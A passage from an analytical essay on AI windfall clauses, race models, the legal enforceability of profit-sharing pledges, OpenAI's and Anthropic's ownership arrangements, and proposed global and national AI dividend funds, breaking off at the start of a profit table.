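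A windfall clause would also make losing the race worse for rival executives. They tend to own shares in the winning company through index funds and pension accounts, so under ordinary corporate governance they receive a small part of its profits. The clause would let the winner spend some of that money on causes the executives might detest.

The race model can account for this objection by giving the winner and loser different donation enmities. Suppose the winner values the money it directs as much as its own profits, while the loser's donation enmity is 0.8. In the worked case, the 56% pledge then raises effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.67 and lowers the winner's safety from 0.5 to about 0.38, whereas the same pledge made the race fully safe under neutral control.

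Several commenters suggested remedies. One asked whether board oversight would help. Larks thought it might prevent gross abuses, such as buying yachts, but would still let management choose between, say, funding opera and funding civil liberties. Another commenter proposed letting shareholders direct the money in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would weaken the chief executive's incentive to race, but pointed out that shareholders who already gave to charity could count the pledged money towards what they would have given anyway.

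The most direct reply was that O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal already sends the money to bodies outside the company's control. Larks answered that the criticism concerned how companies were likely to carry out the idea. Larks knew of no company that had both signed a clause and set up a legally binding trust, and expected that management would strongly influence the design of any trust it created.

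Both sides have a point, so a company should name an independent distributor in the contract when it signs. Larks similarly proposes that companies fix the beneficiaries in advance, and preferably all choose the same ones. The candidates include equal cash payments to everyone in the world, the United Nations, the US government, and a fund that buys shares across the global stock market and never sells them. Larks considers none ideal. For example, sharing the windfall among investors in all the competing AI companies might reduce the incentive to race, but would probably break antitrust law.

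An independent distributor keeps the money out of the winner's hands, but it does not ensure that rivals care about the people who receive it. Effective enmity falls only if they do. A trust for global health might fully satisfy the public but do little to reassure a competing laboratory or its government.

### Newer models of sharing the prize

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) treats a windfall clause as a treaty between two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Each state knows that a failure would ruin both, whoever caused it. The loss from a disaster therefore lowers the payoffs from leading and from following by the same amount, so however large the loss is, it gives neither state a reason to let the other go first.

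In Tan's model, a state deploys as soon as the value of the AI reaches

investment ÷ [(1 − 2S) × chance of safety]

where S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser. Suppose that the investment is 10, a disaster would cost each state 100, and the chance of safety is one half. If the winner takes everything, a state will deploy once the AI is worth 20. A planner who counted the losses on both sides would wait until it was worth 220. Sharing the prize can close this gap, but the loser would have to receive about 45% of it, and the share approaches one half as the potential disaster grows.

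Tan cites the 2020 Windfall Clause as a way to provide this share. But Tan's payment goes entirely to the one rival whose behaviour matters, while the 2020 clause would spread a much smaller fraction of the profits across the world, so a competing state might receive almost nothing.

Sharing profits also does not remove the incentive to race for a state or company that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the expected harm from a disaster, so the people most worried about AI can have the strongest reason to race.

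Gan tests the effect of a smaller commercial prize, though not of a pledge. In the main scenario, the prize makes up half of the industry's value and racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the prize makes up only a quarter, labs cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. With the rest of the labs' value unchanged, that is equivalent to removing two-thirds of the prize. Labs slow down because they still have the rest of their business to protect, so a pledge that applied only to extreme profits might slow a race even if rivals disliked the recipients. It would again have to be far larger than the 2020 brackets require.

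Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that when the market is above a critical size, companies race even though they expect to lose value by succeeding.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that companies choose their level of safety once and for all. In its model, each of two companies keeps developing AI until it decides to stop for good. Roughly, a company stops when the risk of disaster from going a little further exceeds the percentage by which its profits would rise. If the companies got no benefit from the donations, a flat pledge would leave this decision unchanged, because it would reduce profits by the same proportion with or without the extra development. A pledge with rising brackets would take a larger share of the later gains and could lead companies to stop sooner.

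The effect of openness on safety also depends on whether companies can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can pause and restart as they watch each other. When the danger is high enough, a leader will pause out of self-interest, without being paid. Pauses are harder to sustain when companies hide new capabilities, because one company can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that openness makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model can't respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too.

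### Newcomers

The companies in Bova and colleagues' model are already racing, so the pledge changes how carefully they race, not whether they enter. Tan also fixes the number of racers, at two, as do both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers. Gan compares industries of different sizes, but the labs in that model don't choose whether to join one.

A newcomer could undo much of what a pledge achieved. Suppose the two companies in the worked case have pledged 56% and the race is fully safe, but then a third company appears, only 0.05 behind the leader. If it signs too, effective enmity stays at 0.25, but the winner's safety falls from 1 to 0.2. If it refuses, the unanimity rule cancels the clause and safety falls to 0.1.

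The pledge also gives an outsider little reason to stay out. In the worked case, winning is worth 0.25 more than losing without a clause and 0.22 more with one. The difference hardly shrinks because the winner keeps less of the prize but no longer risks losing all of it in a disaster. A state with a realistic chance of taking the lead would therefore gain almost as much by trying as it would without the clause. If it lost, it would benefit from the donations as much as if it had never entered, so its only loss would be the cost of its project.

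A race also doesn't necessarily end when somebody wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a two-player model that ends when one player builds superintelligence, but acknowledges that in reality the loser might go on to build its own. A losing state could spend its share of the winner's profits on a rival system.

In some economic models, companies decide whether to enter an AI market. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), an established developer can keep a competitor out by sharing less of its technology or committing to a low price, either of which makes entry unprofitable. Bova and colleagues' pledge and the 2020 clause do not make entry unprofitable, because a newcomer keeps its share of the donations.

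## Holding a company to its pledge

A company that had just earned the largest profits in history would have a strong reason not to pay what it had pledged, and the people who signed the pledge might have left long before. As far as the public record shows, no frontier developer has signed a Windfall Clause, so no court has tested one.

### Whether directors may sign

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges rarely second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a personal stake. Charitable gifts must also be reasonable in size. As a guide, judges look to federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues cite one Delaware case, Sullivan v. Hammer, in which the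 two sides disagreed about whether a company's gift to a museum came to 7% of its net income or more than 15%. The judge approved the gift without deciding who was right.

A windfall payment could be a larger share of profit, reaching 18% for a company that earned 10% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that only the clause's expected cost at signing should count, and they compare the clause to stock options. In 2005, when Facebook was worth about $100 million, it gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him that much in 2005 would have been absurd, but the options were probably a reasonable award because they could easily have ended up worthless.

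The argument weakens as a windfall gets closer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach the directors' duty if windfall profits were imminent, but the problem would start well before then. With a 10% chance of success and ten years to the first payment, the expected cost is about $207 billion, equivalent to paying $20.7 billion every year. That would stay within the 10% guide only if the company already had a taxable income of $207 billion. Directors could no longer argue that the pledge was cheap, though they could still argue that it was worth the price because it made nationalization less likely.

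Some developers have more freedom than an ordinary company to give money away. Since 2025 OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of everyone with a stake in the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Its directors should therefore find a very large gift easier to justify. Chinese company law also instructs companies to bear social responsibilities, but O'Keefe and colleagues describe this as an aspiration that courts do not enforce, and they call their reading of Chinese law preliminary.

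### From signature to payment

A promise to make a gift is not always legally binding. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor take on duties in return, such as publicizing the company's generosity, which would turn the clause into an ordinary contract. American courts often enforce promises to charities even without such an exchange. California and New York require that someone has acted because of the promise, but setting up the distributor would probably meet that requirement.

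Shareholders who disliked the pledge would normally have about three years from the signing to sue in Delaware, and each new payment would not restart that period. In Kahn v. Seaboard, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ship-charter contract from 1986. The judge held that any wrong had occurred when the company signed, and that the later payments were legal obligations. If a company signed its pledge early enough, its shareholders' time to sue would run out while a windfall still looked remote.

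Even if a shareholder proved that the payments breached the directors' duties, O'Keefe and colleagues think a Delaware court would refuse to stop them, because that would take away the contractual rights of an innocent distributor. But in the Revlon takeover case, the court blocked a deal despite the favoured bidder's contract, apparently because that bidder had helped the board shut out a competitor. A court might not see a distributor as innocent either if the signatory's own managers had set it up and staffed it.

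### Ways out of the contract

A signatory might move its profits to a subsidiary or sister company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earned them. Profits moved within the corporate group would then still count, but those of a new company that the same investors founded separately would not.

A company could also pay the profits to shareholders as dividends before the distributor can collect. Delaware law forbids this if the clause is binding, because a company can pay dividends only out of what remains after subtracting its liabilities. The rule protects a payment that is already due much better than one that might fall due in twenty years, since the company may value a remote obligation at close to nothing in its accounts.

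The signatory could also sell its AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the clause would apply to it. Their reply is stronger than they claim, because the clause takes a larger percentage of profits in higher brackets. At a 10% discount rate, the $5 trillion a year in their example is worth $50 trillion today. If the company sold its AI for that sum in a single year, it would owe about $16.5 trillion. If it kept the AI and paid the distributor every year, the payments would be worth $4.9 trillion today.

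An early sale is much harder to prevent. A company that sold promising technology for $80 billion would owe nothing, since that was less than 0.1% of GWP even in 2018. The distributor could argue that the company had sold in bad faith to avoid the clause, but it might win little. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, points out that a court would not take the technology back from a buyer who had acted honestly. The distributor could get only damages, which the court would base on the chance that the technology would have produced a windfall. If the court considered that chance "remote speculation", it would award nothing.

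The directors could lawfully sign because a windfall was unlikely, but if the company later broke the pledge, it could use the same fact to argue that the distributor had lost almost nothing. The analysis suggests that both sides might state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, but concludes that an English court would probably strike this out as a penalty. Such a statement would also help any shareholder who wanted to challenge the signing. Letting a panel of experts set the damages seems more promising, although the company would push for experts who were sceptical about AI.

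A company could refuse to pay. Once the profits appeared in the company's accounts, the distributor could easily prove how much it was owed. But courts generally award only what the other side has lost, without adding a punishment, so refusing can still save the company money on average. Suppose it owes $488 billion, has an 80% chance of losing in court, and would spend $5 billion on the case. Refusing would cost it about $395 billion on average, $93 billion less than paying, not counting any damage to its reputation.

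O'Keefe and colleagues propose no separate safeguard against renegotiation. Two parties to a contract can usually change it if both agree, and a distributor facing years of litigation might accept a smaller sum immediately. The intended recipients could do little about this. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds. The outside party that could sue the managers of the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund should therefore also be able to veto changes to the pledge.

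### A signatory stronger than the courts

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised a broader objection in 2020, which somebody later posted on the EA Forum as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He argued that if a company that had signed a clause made $11 trillion in a year, it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape just that year's obligation. The people drafting the clause might have $10 million. The most unequal legal battle Leike found was the McLibel case, in which McDonald's sued two activists who had about £30,000 for their defence, and the ratio there was below a thousand to one. Leike concluded that nobody knows whether the legal system could withstand a million-to-one imbalance.

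The $10 trillion figure fits Bostrom's original version, in which shareholders might keep only the first trillion. Under the 2020 brackets, with GWP at its 2018 level, the same company would owe about $2.8 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that on escaping the pledge. As one commenter replied, each extra dollar spent on lawyers also achieves less. The distributor would not be limited to the original drafting budget, because law firms would take on a claim worth trillions in return for a share of it. When American states sued the tobacco companies and won $206 billion, their lawyers earned more than $8 billion this way. But even the best lawyers may be unable to repair a loophole left in the contract decades earlier, so Leike's argument is still a good reason to spend heavily on the drafting.

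O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the more serious danger that a company with such profits might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach and a strong record of enforcement, and making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees. They would also consider giving the distributor part of the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help against a very rich company that still obeyed court orders, but would do little if it ignored them. Payment would then depend on whether the company's home government was willing and able to force it to pay.

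### Profits later or shares now

Many of these problems arise because the recipient has to wait for its money. A company could instead hand over shares at the start. The table compares how the two arrangements would usually work under American law, though much would depend on the exact terms.

| | Promise of future profits | Shares handed over now |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The distributor, for breach of contract | The new shareholder, if directors breach their duties |
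| Who can change the terms | The company and the distributor, by agreement | The company cannot simply take the shares back, but it can dilute them by issuing more |
| Takeover | A buyer that merges with the company inherits the promise, but a buyer of its technology usually does not | The holder normally gets the same price as other owners of the same shares |
| Bankruptcy | The distributor can claim as a creditor, but a court may value a remote windfall at almost nothing | Shareholders come last and often get nothing |

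A company with windfall profits is unlikely to go bankrupt, but a developer could fail years before its technology paid off. A bankruptcy court could then sell that technology, free of the pledge, to a competitor.

A promise of shares could also be easier to enforce in an English court. Judges there sometimes treat a company's shares as unique, which makes them more willing to order the company to deliver them instead of paying damages. The law student strongly favours a clause based on shares for this reason.

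A company that hands over shares gives up something of value immediately. A state that owned its shares outright would also keep them if it started a rival AI project. To discourage such projects, a trustee would have to hold the shares and pay out the income on conditions.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise more money. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and any returns above investors' caps were to go to the non-profit. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes co-founder Greg Brockman, who explained the cap by saying that success would create far more value than any existing company had. This arrangement was the closest any frontier developer had come to a Windfall Clause. The non-profit also controlled the subsidiary,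 so it had much more power than an outside distributor would have.

The cap lasted six years. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The change made it easier to raise money. SoftBank could have cut its planned investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept the old structure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

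Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. As a simplification, suppose the old caps let investors take a total of C before the non-profit received anything, and that OpenAI eventually produces V for its owners. The non-profit would have received V − C under the caps, and it receives 0.26V under the new arrangement. The caps were therefore better for it only if

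V > C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35C.

If OpenAI produced C, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps and would now receive 0.26C. If OpenAI produced 10C, the Foundation would have received 9C under the caps and would now receive 2.6C. The Foundation has given up much of its claim on an extreme windfall, the case the caps were designed for, in return for a share of more ordinary success.

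Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defends the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone*, arguing that the non-profit now has a direct path to major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives. OpenAI also gave the Foundation a warrant, a right to acquire more shares, which will be valuable if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. This could restore some of the lost windfall. But Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, does not expect OpenAI to honour the warrant and notes that the company has not revealed the formula. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Mowshowitz has also argued that a sale at fair market value would have left the non-profit with more than half of the company.

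At the end of 2025, the Foundation had $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A funding round in early 2026 raised the value of its stake to more than $180 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. That comparison is a little unfair because the restructuring came only two months before the year ended, but it shows that a foundation can own valuable shares long before it gives away much money.

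OpenAI removed its profit cap without breaking a contract or finding a loophole. The non-profit agreed to the new terms after nearly a year of discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It controlled the company but still agreed to remove the cap, perhaps because its leaders also wanted the company to raise money. All but one of the non-profit's directors sat on the company's board after the restructuring. OpenAI's history suggests that a company is more likely to renegotiate a pledge than to evade it outright, and that a distributor should not share directors with the company that owes it money.

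### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The pledged shares were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price before the company's stock-market listing, as Sataua reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). At the listing price in November 2026, they were worth $112 billion.

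The Anthropic founders' giving pledges are personal promises, so the company itself owes nothing under them, and no charity could sue a founder who withdrew. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and that the founders have not yet decided the timing, amounts or recipients.

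The gifts would not transfer control of the company either. The founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and they can give away their other shares without losing that vote, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A separate trust elects most of the board.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary, unilateral commitments to pause development, part of a loosening of safety rules that Axios reported. Those commitments were company policy, so Anthropic could change them without anyone else's consent, and the founders' pledges are no harder to revoke.

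Faisal reports that Anthropic has also given 846.8 million of its own shares, about 5% of the total, to a Public Benefit Fund, and that they were worth roughly $74 billion in late November. This gift does not depend on the founders keeping their word, though its value will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

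## Global dividends and national AI wealth funds

When a company hands over shares, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, someone still has to decide who receives the income. One option is a dividend fund, which holds assets for a population and pays out part of the assets' value each year. Some proposals would pay everyone in the world, but those that reached American politics in 2026 would pay only Americans, so the two kinds would affect rival projects differently.

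### How a dividend fund works

A dividend fund needs a source of assets, a legal owner, a rule for how much to pay out and a list of people to pay. The assets can come from donated shares, from taxes, or from levies, which are special charges on an industry. If the fund pays everyone equally,

yearly payment = value of the fund × payout rate ÷ number of recipients.

Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in its Permanent Fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund now holds $91 billion, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 a person in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. Alaska also uses the fund to support its budget when oil is cheap. Because residents do not own the assets, the state can cut the dividend in a budget crisis, as Yelizarova notes in *The Missing Institution*,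 which proposes a global dividend. Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians have a firmer claim, because tribal law protects the $3,000 to $6,000 that each of them receives twice a year from casino revenue.

Norway has invested its oil money since 1990 in a fund now worth more than $2 trillion, according to the British magazine Prospect. The fund helps support the country's welfare state and owns shares in thousands of companies around the world. Norwegians therefore gain when foreign businesses do well, which would be useful in a fund meant to calm an AI race.

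### Dividends for everyone

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, began designing a worldwide fund that could receive money from a Windfall Clause. The Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that belongs to all of humanity and entitles everyone born on Earth to a share. O'Keefe and colleagues had used the same name for a trust that would treat everybody equally. The Institute's version would pay the poorest first and build up to a minimum income for all.

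In its simplest form, a rising income floor raises the lowest incomes first. Suppose a fund covers three people, who live on $2, $4 and $30 a day, and it has $4 a day to give. It spends $2 raising the poorest person to $4, then splits the other $2 equally between the two poorest, leaving each with $5. The third person gets nothing until the floor passes $30, and reaching that level would cost $54 a day.

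Paying the poorest first is a good way to relieve poverty, but it would do little to discourage rival AI projects. The states with enough chips, electricity and engineers to build a successful rival are mostly rich or middle-income, so their citizens would be the last to receive anything.

Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the organisation that grew out of the Institute's project, argues for a global fund because AI could move income away from the countries least able to replace it. If machines become cheaper than low-wage workers, companies may bring production home, and poorer countries would lose jobs and tax revenue. Yelizarova cites a PwC estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion would go to the Global South outside China.

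Yelizarova thinks the original Windfall Clause is probably insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. The essay considers three other sources of money:

- Public bodies could acquire shares in the companies likely to gain most from AI. They would have to act early, before anyone knew whether the profits would go to AI laboratories, cloud providers, chipmakers or their customers.
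- AI developers could make large companies that automate much of their workforce pay into the fund in return for access to advanced models. A developer outside the scheme could win those customers by not charging them.
- Governments could tax capital income or the productivity gains from AI and send part of the revenue abroad.

Yelizarova accepts that all of these would be hard to coordinate, but expects a crisis to make governments more willing. The Great Depression and the Second World War had that effect before the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which led to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. That is plausible, but a fund created only after a crisis would come too late to influence a government deciding now whether to build a rival AI project.

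Recipients also need to hold on to their claims. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold the vouchers cheaply to brokers, and the wealth ended up with a few oligarchs. Yelizarova takes this to show that the public needs education before wealth is distributed. The episode also suggests that people should not be able to sell their right to an AI dividend, at least if the dividend is meant to give them a lasting interest in a shared project.

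The basic-income group Equal Right offers a more detailed funding plan in *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*. Its Global AI Commons Fund could combine taxes on AI chips and data centres, a royalty for training models on human work, a charge on companies that replace workers, shares in AI companies and a windfall tax on large technology companies. It could also take 10–15% of AI developers' revenue above $1 billion. A developer with revenue of $21 billion would owe $2–3 billion a year even if it made a loss, whereas under the 2020 Windfall Clause it would owe nothing. This levy could start funding dividends long before any company earned a windfall.

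No world authority can collect such levies. If only some countries imposed them, developers and chipmakers elsewhere would have lower costs, and a rival project would become more attractive. Equal Right leaves open whether the fund would pay people at state, national or global level, but it wants the payments to be unconditional, so people would keep them even if their government joined a rival project.

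None of these global funds exists yet. In late 2024 the Future of Life Institute began turning its project into a separate non-profit, the Windfall Trust, which now works on policy. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls the Trust a "policy accelerator". The Trust publishes a catalogue of possible responses to economic disruption and, according to *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, also aims to help countries prepare their own plans.

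In August 2026 the Windfall Trust, which began by designing a fund for AI companies' profits, won one of 14 grants from OpenAI, described in the company's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The money will help it run policy working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and start another on international coordination. The projects will report in 2027.

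### Buying into the leading company

Bostrom later proposed spreading ownership of AI companies without creating a global fund. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence under a host government's rules, while people and governments around the world buy their shares. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly resembles this model, since anyone with stock market access can already buy shares in some leading AI companies.

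The fullest version would have a single American company with three classes of shares. Every share would carry a right to profits, but a share would have 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on its class. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might go only to citizens of countries that accepted a common framework for responsible AI. One country might be able to own up to 20% of the company. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the United States could offer the shares with the most votes to countries that helped it restrict exports of AI chips.

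Foreign shareholders in the leading AI company would lose money if a rival project reduced its value, so they would have some reason not to start one. Suppose a government owns 20% of the company, and a rival project would earn the government 10 after costs but reduce the company's value by 30. The government would lose 6 on its shares and still gain 4 overall. It would do better by staying out only if it owned more than a third of the company. It could also sell its shares before starting the rival.

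A share bought at its market price is not a stabilizing payment, because the buyer pays as much as the share is worth. But shares have one advantage over a fixed dividend, which is that foreign owners automatically lose money if a rival harms the leading company, without anyone having to rule on whether their government has defected.

Bostrom says the investment opportunity on offer is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their AI projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. A state might fear that the United States would restrict exports of its best AI systems, and so build its own even if it trusted the United States to respect its shares. Investment could matter more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

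The model also favours people who already have money to invest. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives may be worse, since a project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything). The coefficient is about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and would be 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans. The difference is small, and a poor country might get almost nothing either way. However, the bias towards wealth is partly an advantage for discouraging rivals, because wealthy investors and governments are the ones who could pay for a rival project.

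### The American proposals of 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide where the money would come from, and called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

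In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that he was floating a different idea, in which leading AI companies would give 5% of their equity to an American sovereign fund (cited in Moon 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would make each large AI company issue enough new shares to give the public half of the company. The table shows how the three levies would affect ownership, assuming that companies pay in new shares and issue no others, and that the public sells none of its shares.

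| Levy | Public stake after one year | Public stake after ten years | What a foreign investor's 4% stake becomes after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% once | 5% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 2.5% every year | 2.5% | 22% | 3.1% |
| 50% once | 50% | 50% | 2% |

Altman's annual tax would eventually overtake the Sanders levy, with the public stake passing one half in the 28th year.

The Sanders bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from advanced models, AI data centres, AI chips or robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year.

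That payment would be 5% of the fund's value, or $350 billion a year, and Congress would have to approve it. The cash might be hard to find, because the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares. If the money came entirely from dividends, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year to all their owners, since the public would hold only half the shares. Many AI companies are spending heavily on computing power instead. The bill does not forbid voluntary sales, so the fund might end up selling shares.

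The levy would also apply whenever a company raised money by issuing new shares, because it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $90 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from a new investor. The company is now worth $100 billion, so the investor needs 10% of it to get fair value, and the fund keeps its half. The fund's stake rises from $45 billion to $50 billion, while the other original owners' stake falls from $45 billion to $40 billion. This would heavily burden developers that need large amounts of capital. Congress could hardly collect shares from a developer in China, which would go on raising money as before.

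The bill has made little progress. In August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed that it had one sponsor and was still before the Senate Finance Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Schena found little progress by late July 2026. Trump said in June that the administration would "look into" a public stake in AI companies, according to Columbia Gorge News, and Vice President Vance had indicated support for one. The administration has made 30 investments, worth $27 billion in total, in other strategic companies. Schena notes that the income from these investments goes to the government with no set purpose, so a public stake in AI would not necessarily lead to a dividend.

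### What a national fund does to rivals

A fund that pays only Americans gives a foreign government no reason not to start a rival AI project. The Sanders levy could even weaken an existing reason, because the new shares it requires would halve foreign investors' stakes in American AI companies. Bostrom's model relies on those stakes to discourage rivals. Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to impose special punitive taxes on AI companies, because foreigners will not invest much if they expect to lose their shares.

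A national fund could also give the host government a financial interest in winning the race. Prospect argues that if the US government held hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares, it would want the companies to succeed and would be reluctant to regulate them aggressively. Altman might therefore consider 5% a bargain, especially if it encouraged the government to ban competing Chinese models. Norway, similarly, still issues licences for oil and gas projects in the Arctic despite its environmental progress.

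A country that depended on income from its own AI companies would also have more to lose from a rival's success. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that means higher enmity, which makes the winner less careful. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 in the earlier two-company example would reduce the winner's safety from 0.5 to 0.42.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the plan would give the government incentives to make sure AI companies never fail. The bill partly addresses this by barring the fund from rescuing them. But the ban covers only the fund's money, so the government could still help the companies with contracts or trade restrictions.

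A broader portfolio would reduce the problem. OpenAI's proposed fund would invest in many businesses that use AI, and these could do well whichever developer won. If a fund also bought shares in foreign developers, as Norway's fund does with foreign companies, the public would have less reason to fear a foreign success. Schena reports that Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun to include AI-focused sovereign funds in their long-term plans. If each fund invested mainly in companies in its own country, more governments would have a financial interest in racing.

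### The case for starting at home

Sanders wants public ownership to make AI development slower and safer as well as to pay dividends. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The bill would protect these directors from legal challenge if they put public safety ahead of profit. With half the votes, the commission could block many reckless decisions, so the fund might make companies more cautious even if it gave the government a reason to want them to win.

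The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, worries that directors with the same goals at every AI company would lead the companies to coordinate. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. Coordination could harm customers by weakening competition, but it might be the plan's main attraction for safety, since in Gan's model a rule binding every lab achieves far more than restraint by one. The commission would have no votes in a purely foreign project, though, and American restraint might let that project catch up.

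A national fund is also more likely to win public consent. About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a sovereign fund, according to Schena. A government whose own citizens were losing jobs to AI would find it hard to send the profits abroad, so it might need to pay a dividend at home first. It could do so without waiting for a treaty. Once a public body owned the shares, Congress could assign part of the income to a global fund without negotiating with each company.

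The Sanders bill would pay only people in the United States, although its findings state that AI gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and that the wealth must benefit humanity. Equal Right therefore sees the plan as pointing towards something larger. OpenAI's paper focuses on the United States, but it also states that solutions "must ultimately be global", as The Decoder reports.

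Extending a national dividend to other countries would be difficult once people depended on it. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so sharing the money equally worldwide would cut a $1,000 payment to about $42. Alaska has paid dividends for more than forty years and still pays only its own residents. If Congress wanted a national fund to lead to a global one, it would do better to reserve part of the income for other countries from the start. Setting aside a tenth of the Sanders payout would provide $35 billion a year and cost each American about $100.

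## How much money there would be, and whose it is

Unlike the Sanders fund, which would need an act of Congress, a Windfall Clause needs no legislation. Recent company accounts show roughly how much the clause's 2020 brackets would raise.

### What the brackets would raise today

No technology company was profitable enough to owe anything when O'Keefe and colleagues drew up the brackets, but the profits of at least two have since passed the threshold of 0.1% of gross world product.

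The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026, put GWP at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and forecast $126.3 trillion for 2026, so a company would start paying this year at a profit of about $126 billion. The April figure is still a fair guide, because the IMF raised its growth forecast only slightly in October, to 3.1% (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026).

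Nvidia (2026) earned $141.5 billion before tax in the financial year that ended in January. Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion for the year to September. Its net income was $132.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026), so its profit was above the threshold even after tax. Apple's pre-tax profit was probably about $153 billion, if its tax rate for the year was the same as it seems to have been in the last quarter.

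| Company and period | Pre-tax profit | Share of GWP | Owed under the brackets |
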